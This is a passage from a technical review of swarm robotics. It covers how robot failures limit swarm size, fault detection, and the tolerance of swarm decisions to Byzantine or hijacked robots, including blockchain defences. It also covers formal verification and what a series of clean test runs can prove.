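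These figures are a long extrapolation from runs with ten robots, which supplied both the 90% requirement and the 87.9 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the requirement may not hold for larger swarms, and they assume that the swarm stays roughly circular as it grows. The model overstates the risk of failure in some respects, since it counts two anchors among ten robots as certain failure when the real swarm got through in six runs out of ten. But it covers only one escape, so it understates the risk for a long mission that may need several.

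Bjerknes and Winfield argue that the exact numbers matter less than whether reliability rises or falls as a swarm grows, because one swarm that becomes less reliable is enough to refute the claim that swarms are robust and scalable by nature. They are right, but one example does not show how common such swarms are. Bjerknes and Winfield expect the k-out-of-N formula to apply wherever a task needs several robots to interact. Where each robot could do the whole job alone and more robots only speed it up, a breakdown mainly slows the work.

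### From moving together to choosing together

A robot with dead motors can anchor a moving group, but it cannot hold back a decision in the same way because an opinion has no location. The nearest equivalent is a robot that can still broadcast but can no longer inspect a site or respond to its neighbours. A robot with dead motors can also anchor the group after the decision, if the robots have to travel to the chosen block together.

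The k-out-of-N formula carries over more directly. If a decision needs forty-five of the fifty robots, six silent robots are enough to prevent it. If T is 480 minutes, the probability that at least forty-five robots are still working after an hour is only about 46%. This probability depends heavily on T. In the trials with 100 Kilobots, an average of 0.7 robots broke down in each 90-minute run, which implies a mean time before failure of more than 200 hours. At that rate, losing six of fifty robots in an hour would be extremely unlikely. But that figure comes from robots moving across a laboratory floor and should not be expected to hold on wet rubble.

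The Kilobot trials contained a few faulty robots by accident, but Michael Crosscombe and his co-workers included them deliberately in an experiment described in Robohub's *Robust distributed decision-making in robot swarms* (2017). On average, 10% of their 400 Kilobots malfunctioned by adopting one of two options at random and advertising it. The better option had a quality of 9 and the other a quality of 7.

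The team compared two update rules. Under the voter rule, the swarm settled quickly, but on average fewer than 90% of the robots came to favour the better option. With a "three-valued" rule much like cross-inhibition, all the working robots favoured the better option after just over four minutes.

The undecided state helps because a single message from a faulty robot can no longer convert a healthy one. Under the voter rule, some healthy robots are always copying a faulty neighbour, so the swarm can pick the right option and still miss a 90% threshold, which would look to the operator like a failure to decide.

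This is encouraging evidence from physical robots for leaving a swarm to cope with random faults. It does not cover faults that all favor the same option, because the faulty Kilobots advertised each option equally often and their errors partly cancelled out.

### How robots find a faulty neighbour

The operator's swarm could leave broken robots out of its count if the other robots knew which ones were broken. One simple method is for every robot to signal at regular intervals, so that silence indicates a fault. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis note in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* that this is one of the few methods demonstrated on real robots, and only for complete failures. It therefore misses faulty robots that keep signalling, which do more harm than robots that have failed completely.

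Their own method relies on behaviour. Over ten seconds, each robot records six yes-or-no facts about every neighbour in range, such as whether it has other robots close by. Robots exchange these records and keep the majority version of each. A program modelled on the immune system then learns during the mission which behaviour is normal for the swarm and marks the rest as abnormal. The robots vote on each neighbour, and a robot that receives more than five votes about a neighbour passes the verdict on to the others.

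Tarapore and colleagues tested this on twenty simulated e-pucks, one of them faulty, with seven types of fault and five group behaviours. In the four simpler behaviours, such as flocking, the swarm identified the faulty robot 89% of the time on average for five of the fault types, including all the motor failures. For the other two, it identified a robot with disconnected proximity sensors 55% of the time and one with a scrambled distance-and-direction sensor 32% of the time.

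When the robots foraged, the last figure fell to 1%, because they hardly used that sensor and the faulty robot behaved like the rest. Such a fault does no harm until the task changes and the swarm has to rely on the sensor that was already broken.

The swarm wrongly flagged healthy robots between 1% and 3% of the time, so a swarm of fifty would have about one healthy robot flagged at any moment. In two flocking runs, it flagged robots only because they had taken longer to find the flock. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the robots observe for longer before they vote, but the swarm then takes longer to detect real faults. In one set of tests, detection took 51 seconds on average, which is short compared with the nine minutes by which an anchor delayed the beacon swarm.

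### When most of the robots are wearing out

Comparing robots with their neighbours to find faults works best when most of them are healthy, but dust and wear affect all of them. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) cites field research that found that gradual build-up of debris is among the most common causes of failure. O'Keeffe simulated swarms in which motors and sensors deteriorated step by step. His detector compares each robot's recent speed, turning and power use with those of the others and, in some versions, with a stored record of earlier faults.

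When one robot in ten had worn motors, the detector flagged it for 64% to 86% of the time it should have, depending on the detector's version and how worn the other robots were. The median false-alarm rate was zero. False alarms stayed rare when up to five of the ten robots had deteriorating motors but became more frequent with six or more, because a healthy robot then differs from the majority. Voting has a similar weakness, because agreement among robots does not reveal an error that most of them share. If an operator sees no warnings, the swarm may be healthy, or its robots may all have worn out to a similar degree. One version of the sensor detector produced frequent false alarms at every swarm size.

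### Shutting down, sending home or recharging

Once the swarm has identified a partly failed robot, it can shut it down so that it no longer holds the others in place, but the robot remains an obstacle. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) shows that these obstacles can accumulate. In its simulations, 5, 10 or 20 robots carried resources back to a base while they gradually wore out, and a new robot replaced each one that shut down. The abandoned robots blocked corridors two metres wide, sometimes completely, and formed clusters in open space. Robots steering around a dead one spend longer beside it, so they are more likely to break down there and make the obstacle bigger.

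O'Keeffe proposes instead to send robots back for maintenance while they can still drive. With his own detector, this yielded at least 64% more resources than shutting them down in every usable comparison but one. These comparisons are biased towards the proposal, because the detector tends to flag robots earlier than is ideal for shutting them down. Returning robots to base usually yielded within a few per cent of what shutdown achieved with perfect detection at the best possible moment. The results ranged from 16% worse to 50% better, apart from one case that was 78% worse, in which five robots had to stay in a communication chain and were too few to do so.

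Sending robots home saves them from being abandoned, but it requires a base within reach and someone or something there to repair them. O'Keeffe's simulation assumes the repair always works. In the earthquake street, a robot deep in the rubble might have a long way back, so it would have to turn round sooner, and a false alarm would waste more search time.

Timmis and colleagues simulated ways to repair robots with flat batteries on the spot. Without repair, a swarm of ten reached its beacon with two failed robots but stopped with three. In their most successful method, a failed robot signals nearby robots for energy, and as many come as are needed to recharge it. They show a green light so that the others treat the group as an obstacle and carry on. With this method, the swarm reached the beacon even when five of its ten robots had failed. But the method cannot fix a broken motor, and the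 researchers had not yet tried it on physical robots, which would need some way to transfer power.

### Whether detection solves the scaling problem

Faster detection would raise the size at which the beacon swarm becomes unreliable. Suppose the robots detected every motor failure immediately and shut down the failed robot, so ten robots got clear in 387 seconds instead of 879. In the extended model, the reliability of a swarm of forty would rise from 51% to about 94%. But a swarm of a hundred would still be only 27% reliable, the same as a swarm of fifty without detection.

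The requirement that 90% keep working may be too strict for dead robots, since a swarm of ten always coped with two dead ones. Relaxing it to 80% would allow the swarm to grow to about 165 robots before its reliability fell to one half. There would still be a limit, because the time to get clear grows with the size of the swarm. These estimates also assume perfect detection, which none of the simulated detectors achieved, and none of the detection studies described here tested more than twenty robots.

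A designer can avoid much of the problem by splitting the robots into teams that move separately. In the extended model without detection, five teams of ten would each be about 97% reliable, compared with 27% for a single group of fifty. All five teams would get through about 84% of the time, and if one got stuck, the other forty robots could keep searching.

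## What happens when some robots are hijacked or deceived

A robot with a worn sensor misleads its neighbours by accident, and its errors may partly cancel out those of other broken robots. An attacker who controls several robots can make them all commit whichever error does the most harm. A "Byzantine robot" is any robot that sends wrong or inconsistent information, whether through fault or malice. *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats faulty and malicious robots together because the other robots often can't tell them apart. For example, a robot that reports nothing may have broken wheels or be keeping quiet on purpose.

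A zealot is a Byzantine robot that never changes its opinion, whatever its neighbours broadcast. In a Sybil attack, one robot poses as several, so the others count its opinion more than once. The case for letting swarms decide without oversight depends on the honest robots being able to outvote or exclude such robots without human help.

### How many zealots it takes to change a vote

Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals*, model a choice between two options in a large, well-mixed swarm. Suppose some zealots always advertise the worse block, as often as an honest robot would advertise the better one. Let a and b be the shares of honest robots that favour the better and the worse block, q the worse block's quality divided by the better one's, and z the number of zealots per honest robot. Under the voter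 rule, honest robots leave the worse block at a rate proportional to b × a and join it at a rate proportional to a × (qb + z). The two flows balance when b = qb + z, which gives

b = z / (1 − q).

If the worse block is 90% as good as the better one, one zealot (a robot that always favors the worse block) for every twenty honest robots is enough to keep half the honest robots favoring the worse block.

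Antonic and colleagues count a swarm as decided when 70% of the honest robots agree. The numbers in the table come from applying their equations to fifty honest robots that start evenly split. Under the majority rule, each robot polls eight neighbours. The equations describe very large swarms, so the numbers are approximate for a swarm this small.

| Quality of the worse block, relative to the better one | Voter rule chooses correctly with up to | Voter rule chooses wrongly from | Majority rule chooses correctly with up to | Majority rule chooses wrongly from |
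|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 zealots | 18 zealots | 12 zealots | 13 zealots |
| 75% | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A swarm using the majority rule can withstand more zealots than one using the voter rule and still choose correctly, but one more zealot then tips it to the worse option. With the voter rule, the swarm stalls over a wide range of zealot numbers between those where it chooses correctly and those where it chooses wrongly. Antonic and colleagues score a stall as the worst possible outcome, below even a wrong choice, which favours the majority rule in their comparison. An operator watching the swarm might still prefer a stall, because she could see that something was wrong.

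The majority rule also requires more communication. A robot reads one message per time step under the voter rule and eight under this majority rule. Antonic and colleagues found that 15% to 20% of the robots could use the voter rule without making the average decision worse. With 20%, the average robot reads 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.6 messages per step instead of eight. This reduction holds only if robots adopt a new opinion directly, without first entering an undecided state, and nobody has yet tested it on a swarm of realistic size.

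Simulated robots that have to find the options for themselves are much easier to mislead. In *Keep calm and vote on*, Canciani, Talamali and colleagues simulated 100 robots, five of which were zealots for the same inferior option. The rest started with no opinion and no knowledge of the options. With four options, the five zealots led the swarm to an option only 40% as good as the best under most of the rules tested. The equations above would predict that the voter rule easily withstands so few zealots when the options differ so much in quality. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that the zealots were broadcasting from the start, while the honest robots were still searching.

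Majority-based rules also resisted best in these simulations. Canciani and colleagues also tried robots that always oppose the majority, which slowed the decision, and robots that change their opinion at every step, which could prevent a decision altogether. The most resilient rule overall combined majority polling with cross-inhibition. Antonic and colleagues, however, found that cross-inhibition helps robots that use the voter rule but makes a majority-rule swarm worse. Their model had two options and Canciani's simulations had up to six, so an engineer would need to test the majority rule with and without cross-inhibition on the task at hand. The only physical test of these attacks was preliminary. It used 50 Kilobots, five of which opposed the majority, and its results agreed with the simulations.

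### Why ten robots can tolerate three liars

None of these rules tries to identify the zealots, and none comes with a guarantee. Computer scientists have long studied a stricter problem, which is to make all the honest parties reach the same decision whatever the Byzantine ones do. The classical result is that N parties can guarantee agreement despite f Byzantine ones, without signed messages, only if

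N ≥ 3f + 1.

Three robots therefore cannot tolerate a single liar. Suppose robot A announces its choice to B and C, who then tell each other what they heard. B hears "east" from A, but C says that A told it "west". Either A told them different things or C is lying, and B cannot tell which. Because C might be the liar, B has to follow A and go east. But if A is the liar, C goes west for the same reason, and the two honest robots end up going in different directions. With a fourth robot, each receiver can compare three versions of A's announcement and take the majority.

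Ten robots can tolerate at most three Byzantine ones, since 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, and tolerating four would take thirteen robots. Suppose the swarm makes a choice once enough robots confirm it. If three robots may stay silent, the swarm can't wait for more than seven confirmations. Any two groups of seven share at least four robots, so at least one shared robot is honest and will not confirm two different choices. If four robots may be Byzantine, the swarm can wait for only six confirmations. Two groups of six may share only two robots, and both could be Byzantine, confirming "east" to one group and "west" to the other.

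Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem easier, because B can show C exactly what A signed. But they relax the one-third limit only if messages arrive within a known time. Pacheco and colleagues report that the protocol their robots use tolerates just under half the robots being Byzantine when all are perfectly synchronised, and a third when they are not. A signature also proves only who sent a message, so a hijacked robot, which still has its key, can sign a false one.

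### What short-range radio does to the guarantee

The simplest version of the theorem assumes that every party can reach every other directly, which robots in a swarm usually can't. In one arena of 3.6 square metres, eight robots with a communication range of 10 centimetres were each connected to 0.24 others on average, so most of the time a robot had no other robot in range. If messages have to pass through other robots, unsigned agreement also requires at least 2f + 1 separate routes between any two robots, where f is the number of robots that might send false messages. If three robots might do so, seven routes are needed, but a robot with four neighbours can have at most four.

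A limit on Byzantine robots that holds for the whole swarm may also fail among the few robots that one robot polls. Suppose three of ten robots are Byzantine and an honest robot polls three of the other nine at random. At least two of the three it polls will be Byzantine 19 times in 84, or about 23% of the time. An attacker who could choose where to send the Byzantine robots would make this more likely.

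Delays also cause problems, because the other robots cannot distinguish a robot that has driven behind a wall from a hijacked one that is not answering. If the ten robots split into two groups of five, neither group can collect seven confirmations, so a safe protocol has to wait until the groups regain contact. If the swarm lowers the requirement to save time, the two groups could make conflicting decisions.

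The theorem also assumes that everyone knows who the parties are. Nine honest robots can tolerate at most four false identities, because tolerating four requires 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 members in total. A single hijacked robot that posed as five could therefore defeat them. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the list of members before the mission, but then they need a trusted way to add any reinforcements.

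Robots that fail by accident count toward the same limit as hijacked ones. If a swarm of ten can tolerate three faulty robots, and dust has left two reporting false readings, it can withstand only one hijacked robot. An engineer who plans for attackers without counting breakdowns will overestimate how many hijacked robots the swarm can withstand.

### Charging robots for false reports

Robots can restore a common view by keeping a blockchain, a shared record that every robot stores and that they add to in batches called blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so the other robots can detect when one of them alters an old entry. The record can also hold a program called a smart contract. Every robot runs it on the same entries and gets the same result, so each has a count for the whole swarm, which a robot polling its neighbours lacks.

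*Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) first tested this on twenty simulated robots that had to decide whether black or white tiles covered more of the floor. White covered 66%. Up to nine Byzantine robots always voted for black and claimed to be completely sure. With the standard voter and majority rules, a small number of them pushed the chance of a correct result below one half. When the robots ran the same rules through a blockchain, the chance stayed above one half for almost every number of Byzantine robots. The researchers stopped each run once all the honest robots agreed. They note that the standard rules would always have ended on the wrong colour if the runs had continued.

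The program in this experiment banned any robot that voted for a colour other than the one the record listed as its current opinion. This never bans an honest robot by mistake, but it detects only contradictions and misses false readings. The researchers also tested a rule under which a robot changes its opinion only if a neighbour reports a higher quality. A Byzantine robot that always reported the maximum could keep its opinion without ever contradicting the record, and the blockchain gave much less protection against such robots.

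A later version goes after the readings themselves. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, had robots estimate what percentage of the floor was white, in these steps:

1. Each robot samples the floor once a second as it drives around and keeps a running estimate.
2. It pays 40 tokens to submit that estimate to the shared program.
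3. When the program has as many estimates as there are robots, it averages them. From the second round on, it first discards any estimate more than 20 percentage points from the current average.
4. Robots whose estimates it accepts get their 40 tokens back and share equally the tokens that the others lost.

If the program accepts thirteen estimates and rejects three, the three robots lose 120 tokens in total and each of the thirteen gains about nine. All robots also receive a small income, at increasingly long intervals, so that they can afford their first reports. Later, a robot whose reports keep being rejected runs out of tokens and can no longer influence the result.

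The team tested this on 24 physical robots, up to nine of which always reported 0% white when the true figure was 25%. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points even with nine Byzantine robots, whereas the error of a plain average grew roughly in proportion to their number. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error was below 3 percentage points. The team ran each setting only five times with physical robots and twenty times in simulation.

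Nine out of 24 is more than a third, but this does not contradict the classical limit, because the nine robots lied about the floor and did not try to corrupt the record or stop the others from agreeing on it. Their lie was also crude, and Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter Byzantine robots could get around their program. Suppose the estimate has settled at 25% and nine robots start reporting 10%. They are within the 20-point margin, so they keep their tokens, and if all 24 robots report equally often, they pull the average down to about 19%. A narrower margin would stop this lie but would also penalise more of the honest robots that have noisy sensors. Even with the 20-point margin, two honest robots in one long run earned far fewer tokens than the rest because their first estimates were inaccurate.

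### What the shared record costs

Messages in the 2018 experiment grew from 2–4 bytes to about 160 bytes, and fifteen minutes of voting produced a record of about 10 megabytes. Robots also had to wait about 102 seconds for six later blocks to confirm an entry before they relied on it. Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi argue in *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem* (2022) that such a scheme is too slow and needs too much computing and bandwidth for the simple robots usually used in swarms. They tried a lighter defence, in which robots learned to adjust the weight they gave to the opinions they received, but it did not perform significantly better than fixed weights.

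The objection to the computing load applies mainly to the 2018 design, which made robots solve computationally demanding puzzles to add a block. The 2023 design replaces the puzzles with a list of approved robots. With 120 simulated robots, the blockchain reached 73.6 megabytes after ten hours, and each robot used about 2 kilobytes of bandwidth per second, less than 1% of its Wi-Fi capacity. These demands are low enough for small, cheap robots to run a blockchain.

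Delay is still a problem. In the 2023 experiments, a new block took at least fifteen seconds, and the swarm took longer to converge as the number of Byzantine robots rose. Strobel and colleagues suggest that a swarm could use the record for decisions where safety matters and leave urgent ones, such as avoiding a collision, to each robot. Choosing a building fits the first kind fairly well. But any such arrangement fails if an attacker controls more than half the robots, and a smaller number may be enough in a group that has lost contact with the rest.

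### Twelve robots at the limit

Pacheco and colleagues designed their system for robots that belong to different owners, who may have reasons to cheat one another. They tested it on twelve small robots with cameras, which had to agree on the colour of a "valuable" landmark in an arena with three landmarks. Each robot drives up to a landmark and submits its colour reading, a vote on whether the landmark is valuable, and a deposit of reputation tokens. The program groups similar readings. Once a group has received two thirds of the possible deposits, the program weights the votes by deposit and accepts the majority result.

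Raising the two-thirds threshold would let attackers with less than a third of the tokens block every decision by abstaining, and lowering it would let them supply more than half the deposits in a vote and win it. Robots on the losing side forfeit their deposits to the winners. The program also issues new tokens to the winners after each vote, which reduces the share held by robots that abstained.

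In 200 trials with physical robots, up to four attackers per trial made false reports, abstained, did both, or got in the other robots' way. The swarm never accepted a false landmark. One or two attackers lengthened the decision by less than 50%, but the delay rose sharply with three or four.

Four attackers among twelve robots is one more than the 3f + 1 rule allows. The eight deposits needed for a vote could come from four attackers and four honest robots, so one honest robot's mistake can decide the outcome. If the attackers abstain instead, all eight honest robots have to report, and one that gets stuck can delay the decision. The team ran 400 longer simulated trials with four attackers, and in five of them the attackers took control and ended up with more than 60% of the tokens.

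Those five trials show a weakness in any system that rewards agreement with the majority. In the other 395, the attackers lost tokens after a correct first decision, which made later decisions safer and faster. The average time per decision fell from 6 minutes to 3.7, and the number of reports fell from 22 to 13. When the attackers won early, the same rule gave them the honest robots' tokens. A failure rate of 1.25% is low for such an extreme case, but a swarm that fails this way does not recover by itself.

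Pacheco and colleagues identify two further problems. The first is that every robot can read the others' reports, so a lazy or dishonest one can earn reputation by repeating what its most trusted peers have said. This makes the agreement look better supported than it is. They propose that robots encrypt their votes until the count. The second is that robots can physically obstruct others. Attackers that parked in front of the landmark slowed the swarm as much as those that combined false reports with abstention, and lost their reputation more slowly. The researchers call protection against physical attacks an open problem, but suggest that the robots could report such attacks, agree on who the attackers are and expel them.

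### When honest robots see a false scene

Every defence described so far compares the robots with one another. *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco's doctoral thesis, calls the underlying difficulty the "oracle problem". A blockchain can check that all the robots ran the same calculation on the same entries, but it cannot check whether a sensor reading matches the world.

Under the rule from the 2023 experiment, a deception that fools most of the swarm can make it reject correct estimates. Suppose someone shines a light that makes some black tiles look white to thirty of fifty honest robots. Those thirty estimate that 60% of the floor is white, while the other twenty correctly estimate 25%. The first average is 46%. In the next round, the program discards the correct estimates because they are 21 points from that average, while the false ones are only 14 points away. The twenty correct robots lose 800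 tokens to the thirty deceived ones, and the swarm settles on 60%.

If a deception reaches all the robots, there is no minority to penalise. For example, somebody could hide a device that knocks and gives off heat in the empty western block. All fifty robots would inspect the block and sign reports of what they sensed. No report would be an outlier, so the vote would pass the two-thirds threshold at once and every robot would keep its tokens. An attacker would have to hijack seventeen of the fifty robots to exceed the classical limit, but could carry out this deception without hijacking any. Better protection against hijacking may therefore encourage attackers to tamper with the scene instead. The pump in the basement has the same effect by accident, but an attacker can choose which building to tamper with and when.

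The way researchers measure success can hide this. Strobel and colleagues knew that exactly 25% of the floor was white, so they could measure how far the swarm's estimate was from the truth. Pacheco and colleagues did not know the true colour values of their landmark, which depend on the camera and the light, so they measured the distance from the honest robots' average reading. If a coloured lamp had shifted every camera's reading by the same amount, the measured error would have been the same. The low error is good evidence that attackers could not move the honest robots away from their average reading, but not that this average was accurate.

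To detect a staged scene, the swarm needs evidence that the attacker has not faked. More varied sensors would help, as they would with the pump. Pacheco and colleagues' idea of mixing robots from several owners could add some of that variety, although they propose it mainly to guard against bias in design and manufacture. The operator could also ask the neighbours, who may know that the western block was empty.

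On the evidence so far, honest robots can outvote or exclude a hijacked minority of up to about a third, provided that the swarm's membership is fixed, messages eventually get through and the false reports are not too subtle. This is not enough to support the autonomy view where somebody has both a motive and an opportunity to stage the evidence the robots observe. Few people would have a motive to fool a rescue swarm, but the enemy of an armed swarm has an obvious reason to set out decoys. An operating envelope for unsupervised use would therefore have to specify who can reach the site, what they would gain from a wrong decision and how many hijacked robots the swarm can tolerate.

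## Whether reliability can be shown before deployment

To set an operating envelope, engineers have to show that the swarm behaves acceptably inside it. This takes both verification, which checks the swarm against written requirements, and validation, which checks that it does its job in the real world. A rescue swarm could pass verification but fail validation if it worked poorly on wet rubble and no requirement covered that condition.

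### Why testing one robot is not enough

Testing one robot thoroughly doesn't show that a swarm of fifty copies will be reliable. The alpha algorithm, a simple rule for keeping a swarm together by radio, shows why. A robot drives straight ahead while it has enough neighbours in range. If it loses them, it turns round and drives back, and once it regains contact it makes a random 90-degree turn and carries on.

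Suppose two of three robots set off east and the third sets off west. The third loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) described this failure. Every robot follows its rule perfectly, so a test of one robot would not have revealed the problem.

Separate proofs for each robot would not solve the problem either. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) points out that a team may behave differently from its members, and that nobody knows how best to connect the methods that suit single robots with those that suit teams. Winfield and Nembrini want engineers to look for design errors in both the individual robots and the swarm, and expect errors to be much harder to find in the swarm.

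### What a checkable requirement looks like

Testing whether a swarm "chooses well" requires a definition that sets a success rate, a majority size and a deadline. For example, the test might require at least 90% of the robots to favour the best site within an hour in at least 95% of runs. The 100 Kilobots would probably have failed this test, because they took about an hour or more on average to pass 90%, so many runs would have missed the deadline.

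The requirement should also state how long the result has to last, because a swarm can undo its own work. Winfield and Nembrini give the example of robots that push pucks into a cluster. If the robots keep running, they may break up the cluster and rebuild it elsewhere.

Abeywickrama and Wilson wrote requirements of this kind for the swarm that runs a public cloakroom, including these:

- The swarm has less than one collision above 0.5 metres per second in a day without faults.
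- Fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery area at any time, where "stationary" means not having moved for more than ten seconds.
- If half the robots develop faults in half their wheels, the number of stationary robots rises by less than 10%.
- Robots slow to below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest.

They chose the thresholds partly by what was realistic for these robots. Somebody else still has to judge whether the public should accept them.

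### Equations for the average and Markov chains for real swarms

The voter rule's guarantee of reaching the better site comes from equations for average behaviour, which leave out chance because they treat the swarm as infinitely large. An engineer can include chance by using a Markov chain, which lists every state the swarm could be in and the probability of each possible next step. For fifty robots and two blocks, the simplest chain has 51 states, from no robots favouring the better block to all fifty. The chain stops at either end because robots that only copy one another cannot change a unanimous opinion.

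Suppose the worse block is 90% as good as the better one. If the engineer leaves out travel time, the next robot to change its opinion switches to the better block with a probability of 1/1.9, or 52.6%. For N robots that start evenly split, and a quality ratio of q, the probability that they all end up favouring the better block is

P = 1 / (1 + q^(N/2)).

With q = 0.9, this gives a 63% chance of success for ten robots, 93% for fifty and 99.5% for a hundred, whereas the average equations predict success every time. An engineer who needs a 95% chance of success would have to use at least 56 robots.

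A Markov chain can also show how much decision time varies. *Self-Organized Collective Decision-Making in Swarms of Autonomous Robots* (Valentini, 2014) describes one for robots that choose between two paths in teams of three. The number of team decisions before consensus varied widely, so a swarm that meets its deadline on average could still miss it often.

Both methods usually assume that the robots mix well, and Valentini acknowledges that such simplifications make the predictions less accurate. Imperfect mixing was probably one reason the Kilobots were slower than their equations predicted. A chain that assumed perfect mixing could give exact results for the model and still mispredict how long real robots would take.

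### Checking every run of a model

The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) notes that field tests and simulations cover only the runs that somebody tried. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and, if one breaks a requirement, lists the steps that led to it. A probabilistic model checker can also calculate how likely the failure is.

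Verifying a swarm before deployment is difficult because it has so many possible states. If each of 100 robots can be in any of five states, the swarm has 5¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, by Konur, Dixon and Fisher, counts how many robots are in each state without tracking which ones. That leaves about 4.6 million combinations, before adding timers and energy levels. The paper uses a program called PRISM, which can handle around ten billion.

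They applied this to robots that search for food, carry it to a nest and rest. The robots use energy to search and gain it from food. Using PRISM, the researchers confirmed that as food grew scarcer, swarms of 100 to 500 robots never fell more than 5% below their starting energy before the time limit. The researchers developed the approach further in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2012).

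For a swarm with a constant food supply, PRISM gave a 59% chance that its energy would stay at or above the starting level after 2,000 seconds. This figure covers every chance of finding food from 0% to 100%. In the simulations, swarms gained energy when that chance was above 50% and lost energy when it was below. The 59% therefore probably depends mostly on the range of conditions the researchers included, and an operator could not use it as the swarm's reliability at a particular site.

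"Every run" also refers only to runs of the model, which left out collision avoidance. At each step, the model moved the average number of robots between states, rounded to a whole number, so it lost much of the randomness that a Markov chain keeps. A model closer to the real software is much harder to check. According to *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), experiments with such models were feasible only for fewer than four robots.

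Statistical model checking samples runs of the model and estimates how often they meet the requirement. It can handle larger models than exhaustive checking, but it cannot prove that no run breaks the requirement. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt used both methods in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* to check a swarm of flying vehicles that searched for a target.

### Proofs for any number of robots

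A check of fifty robots does not settle what forty-three would do after seven had broken down. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, developed a way to cover every size. To check a requirement about a single robot, it works as follows:

1. The program models one robot exactly. For the others, it records which states are occupied but not how many robots occupy them, so one finite model represents swarms of every size.
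2. If the requirement holds in this model, it holds for every swarm size.
3. If it fails, the simplification may be to blame. The program then looks for a cutoff, a number of robots beyond which adding more cannot change the answer.
4. If it finds a cutoff, it checks each swarm size up to that number.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the alpha algorithm on a five-by-five grid. They required every robot to keep regaining contact with the swarm. The program took about nine minutes to find a cutoff of three robots, and about fifteen seconds to show that three robots fail the requirement. Every larger swarm therefore fails it too. Checking each swarm size separately would soon have become impossible. The model had 177,243 states with three robots and 2.76 × 10³⁴ with five, and the check for seven ran out of time.

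The result means that some possible run leaves a robot out of contact for good, but not that such a run is likely. It also depends on all the robots moving at exactly the same speed. A real robot that drove slightly faster than the others would eventually catch up.

The method assumes simple, identical robots in a finite space, and this example left out collision avoidance. The search for a cutoff may also never end, because some swarms have none. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say their conditions cover only a small fraction of possible swarms. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a procedure that always determines whether a swarm in their formal model has a given emergent property, and applies it to another algorithm for gathering robots.

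Another approach is to reason from what each robot senses and does. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) gives a procedure for proving that robots can form a chosen pattern from any starting arrangement, even in unlimited space. The proof requires each robot to move only while its neighbours stand still, which would slow down a rescue swarm.

### From simulation to real robots

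Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested one swarm with several methods and compared the results. Five robots, each 25 centimetres across, searched a cloakroom 3.7 metres square for three carriers and took them to a delivery area. The robots were never allowed to enter a "red" zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time could enter the "amber" zone around it.

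The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one that modelled friction and collisions, and five with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. The detailed simulator ran the same code as the robots, but its results still differed from theirs.

| Average time per trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
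| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The real robots spent between 1.6 and 4 times as long in the forbidden areas as the simulated ones. Some of the difference may be chance, since the robots moved at random and there were only five real trials. Abeywickrama and colleagues also suspect that small inaccuracies in the simulation add up over a run. They could not separate the two causes because that would have required more physical trials, which cost too much.

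Every method showed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule, which was enough to establish that the design needed changing. If every method had instead shown that the swarm was safe, the result would be harder to trust. Had the rule allowed an average of up to 60 seconds in the red zone, the simulated swarm would have passed and the real one would have failed.

The methods were not fully independent either. The team also checked the swarm with PRISM, but filled in the model with averaged data from the two simulators. If a simulator had let the robots turn too sharply, the model would have contained the same mistake.

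Moving from one robot to another can cause similar problems. *Towards applied swarm robotics* calls this the "deployment gap" and cites software that worked on one physical platform but failed on another. For example, a random search pattern tuned for Kilobots performed poorly on e-pucks. Laboratory swarms are also usually crowded, while many proposed uses would spread the robots thinly. The article recommends trials with real robots or, at a minimum, tests in a different simulator from the one used for design. Software that fails in the second simulator is unlikely to work on real robots, but passing does not guarantee success.

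### What a series of clean runs proves

Suppose a swarm chooses correctly in all ten test runs. If its true error rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰. With an error rate of 26%, that probability is still about 5%. Ten clean runs therefore leave a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the error rate. For n clean runs, the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n once n is larger than about twenty.

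| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Valentini and colleagues' Kilobot swarms decided correctly in all ten runs in each of two settings, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 26% for each setting. It falls to 14% if the settings are similar enough to combine. The number of robots doesn't affect this calculation, because all 100 robots in a run contribute to one decision under the same conditions.

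Ten runs can still be enough to compare designs. In the beacon experiment, they were enough to show that a robot with dead motors delays the swarm by many minutes, because the effect was so large. But ten runs are far too few to show that errors are rare. Showing even a 95% success rate takes 59 runs without a failure.

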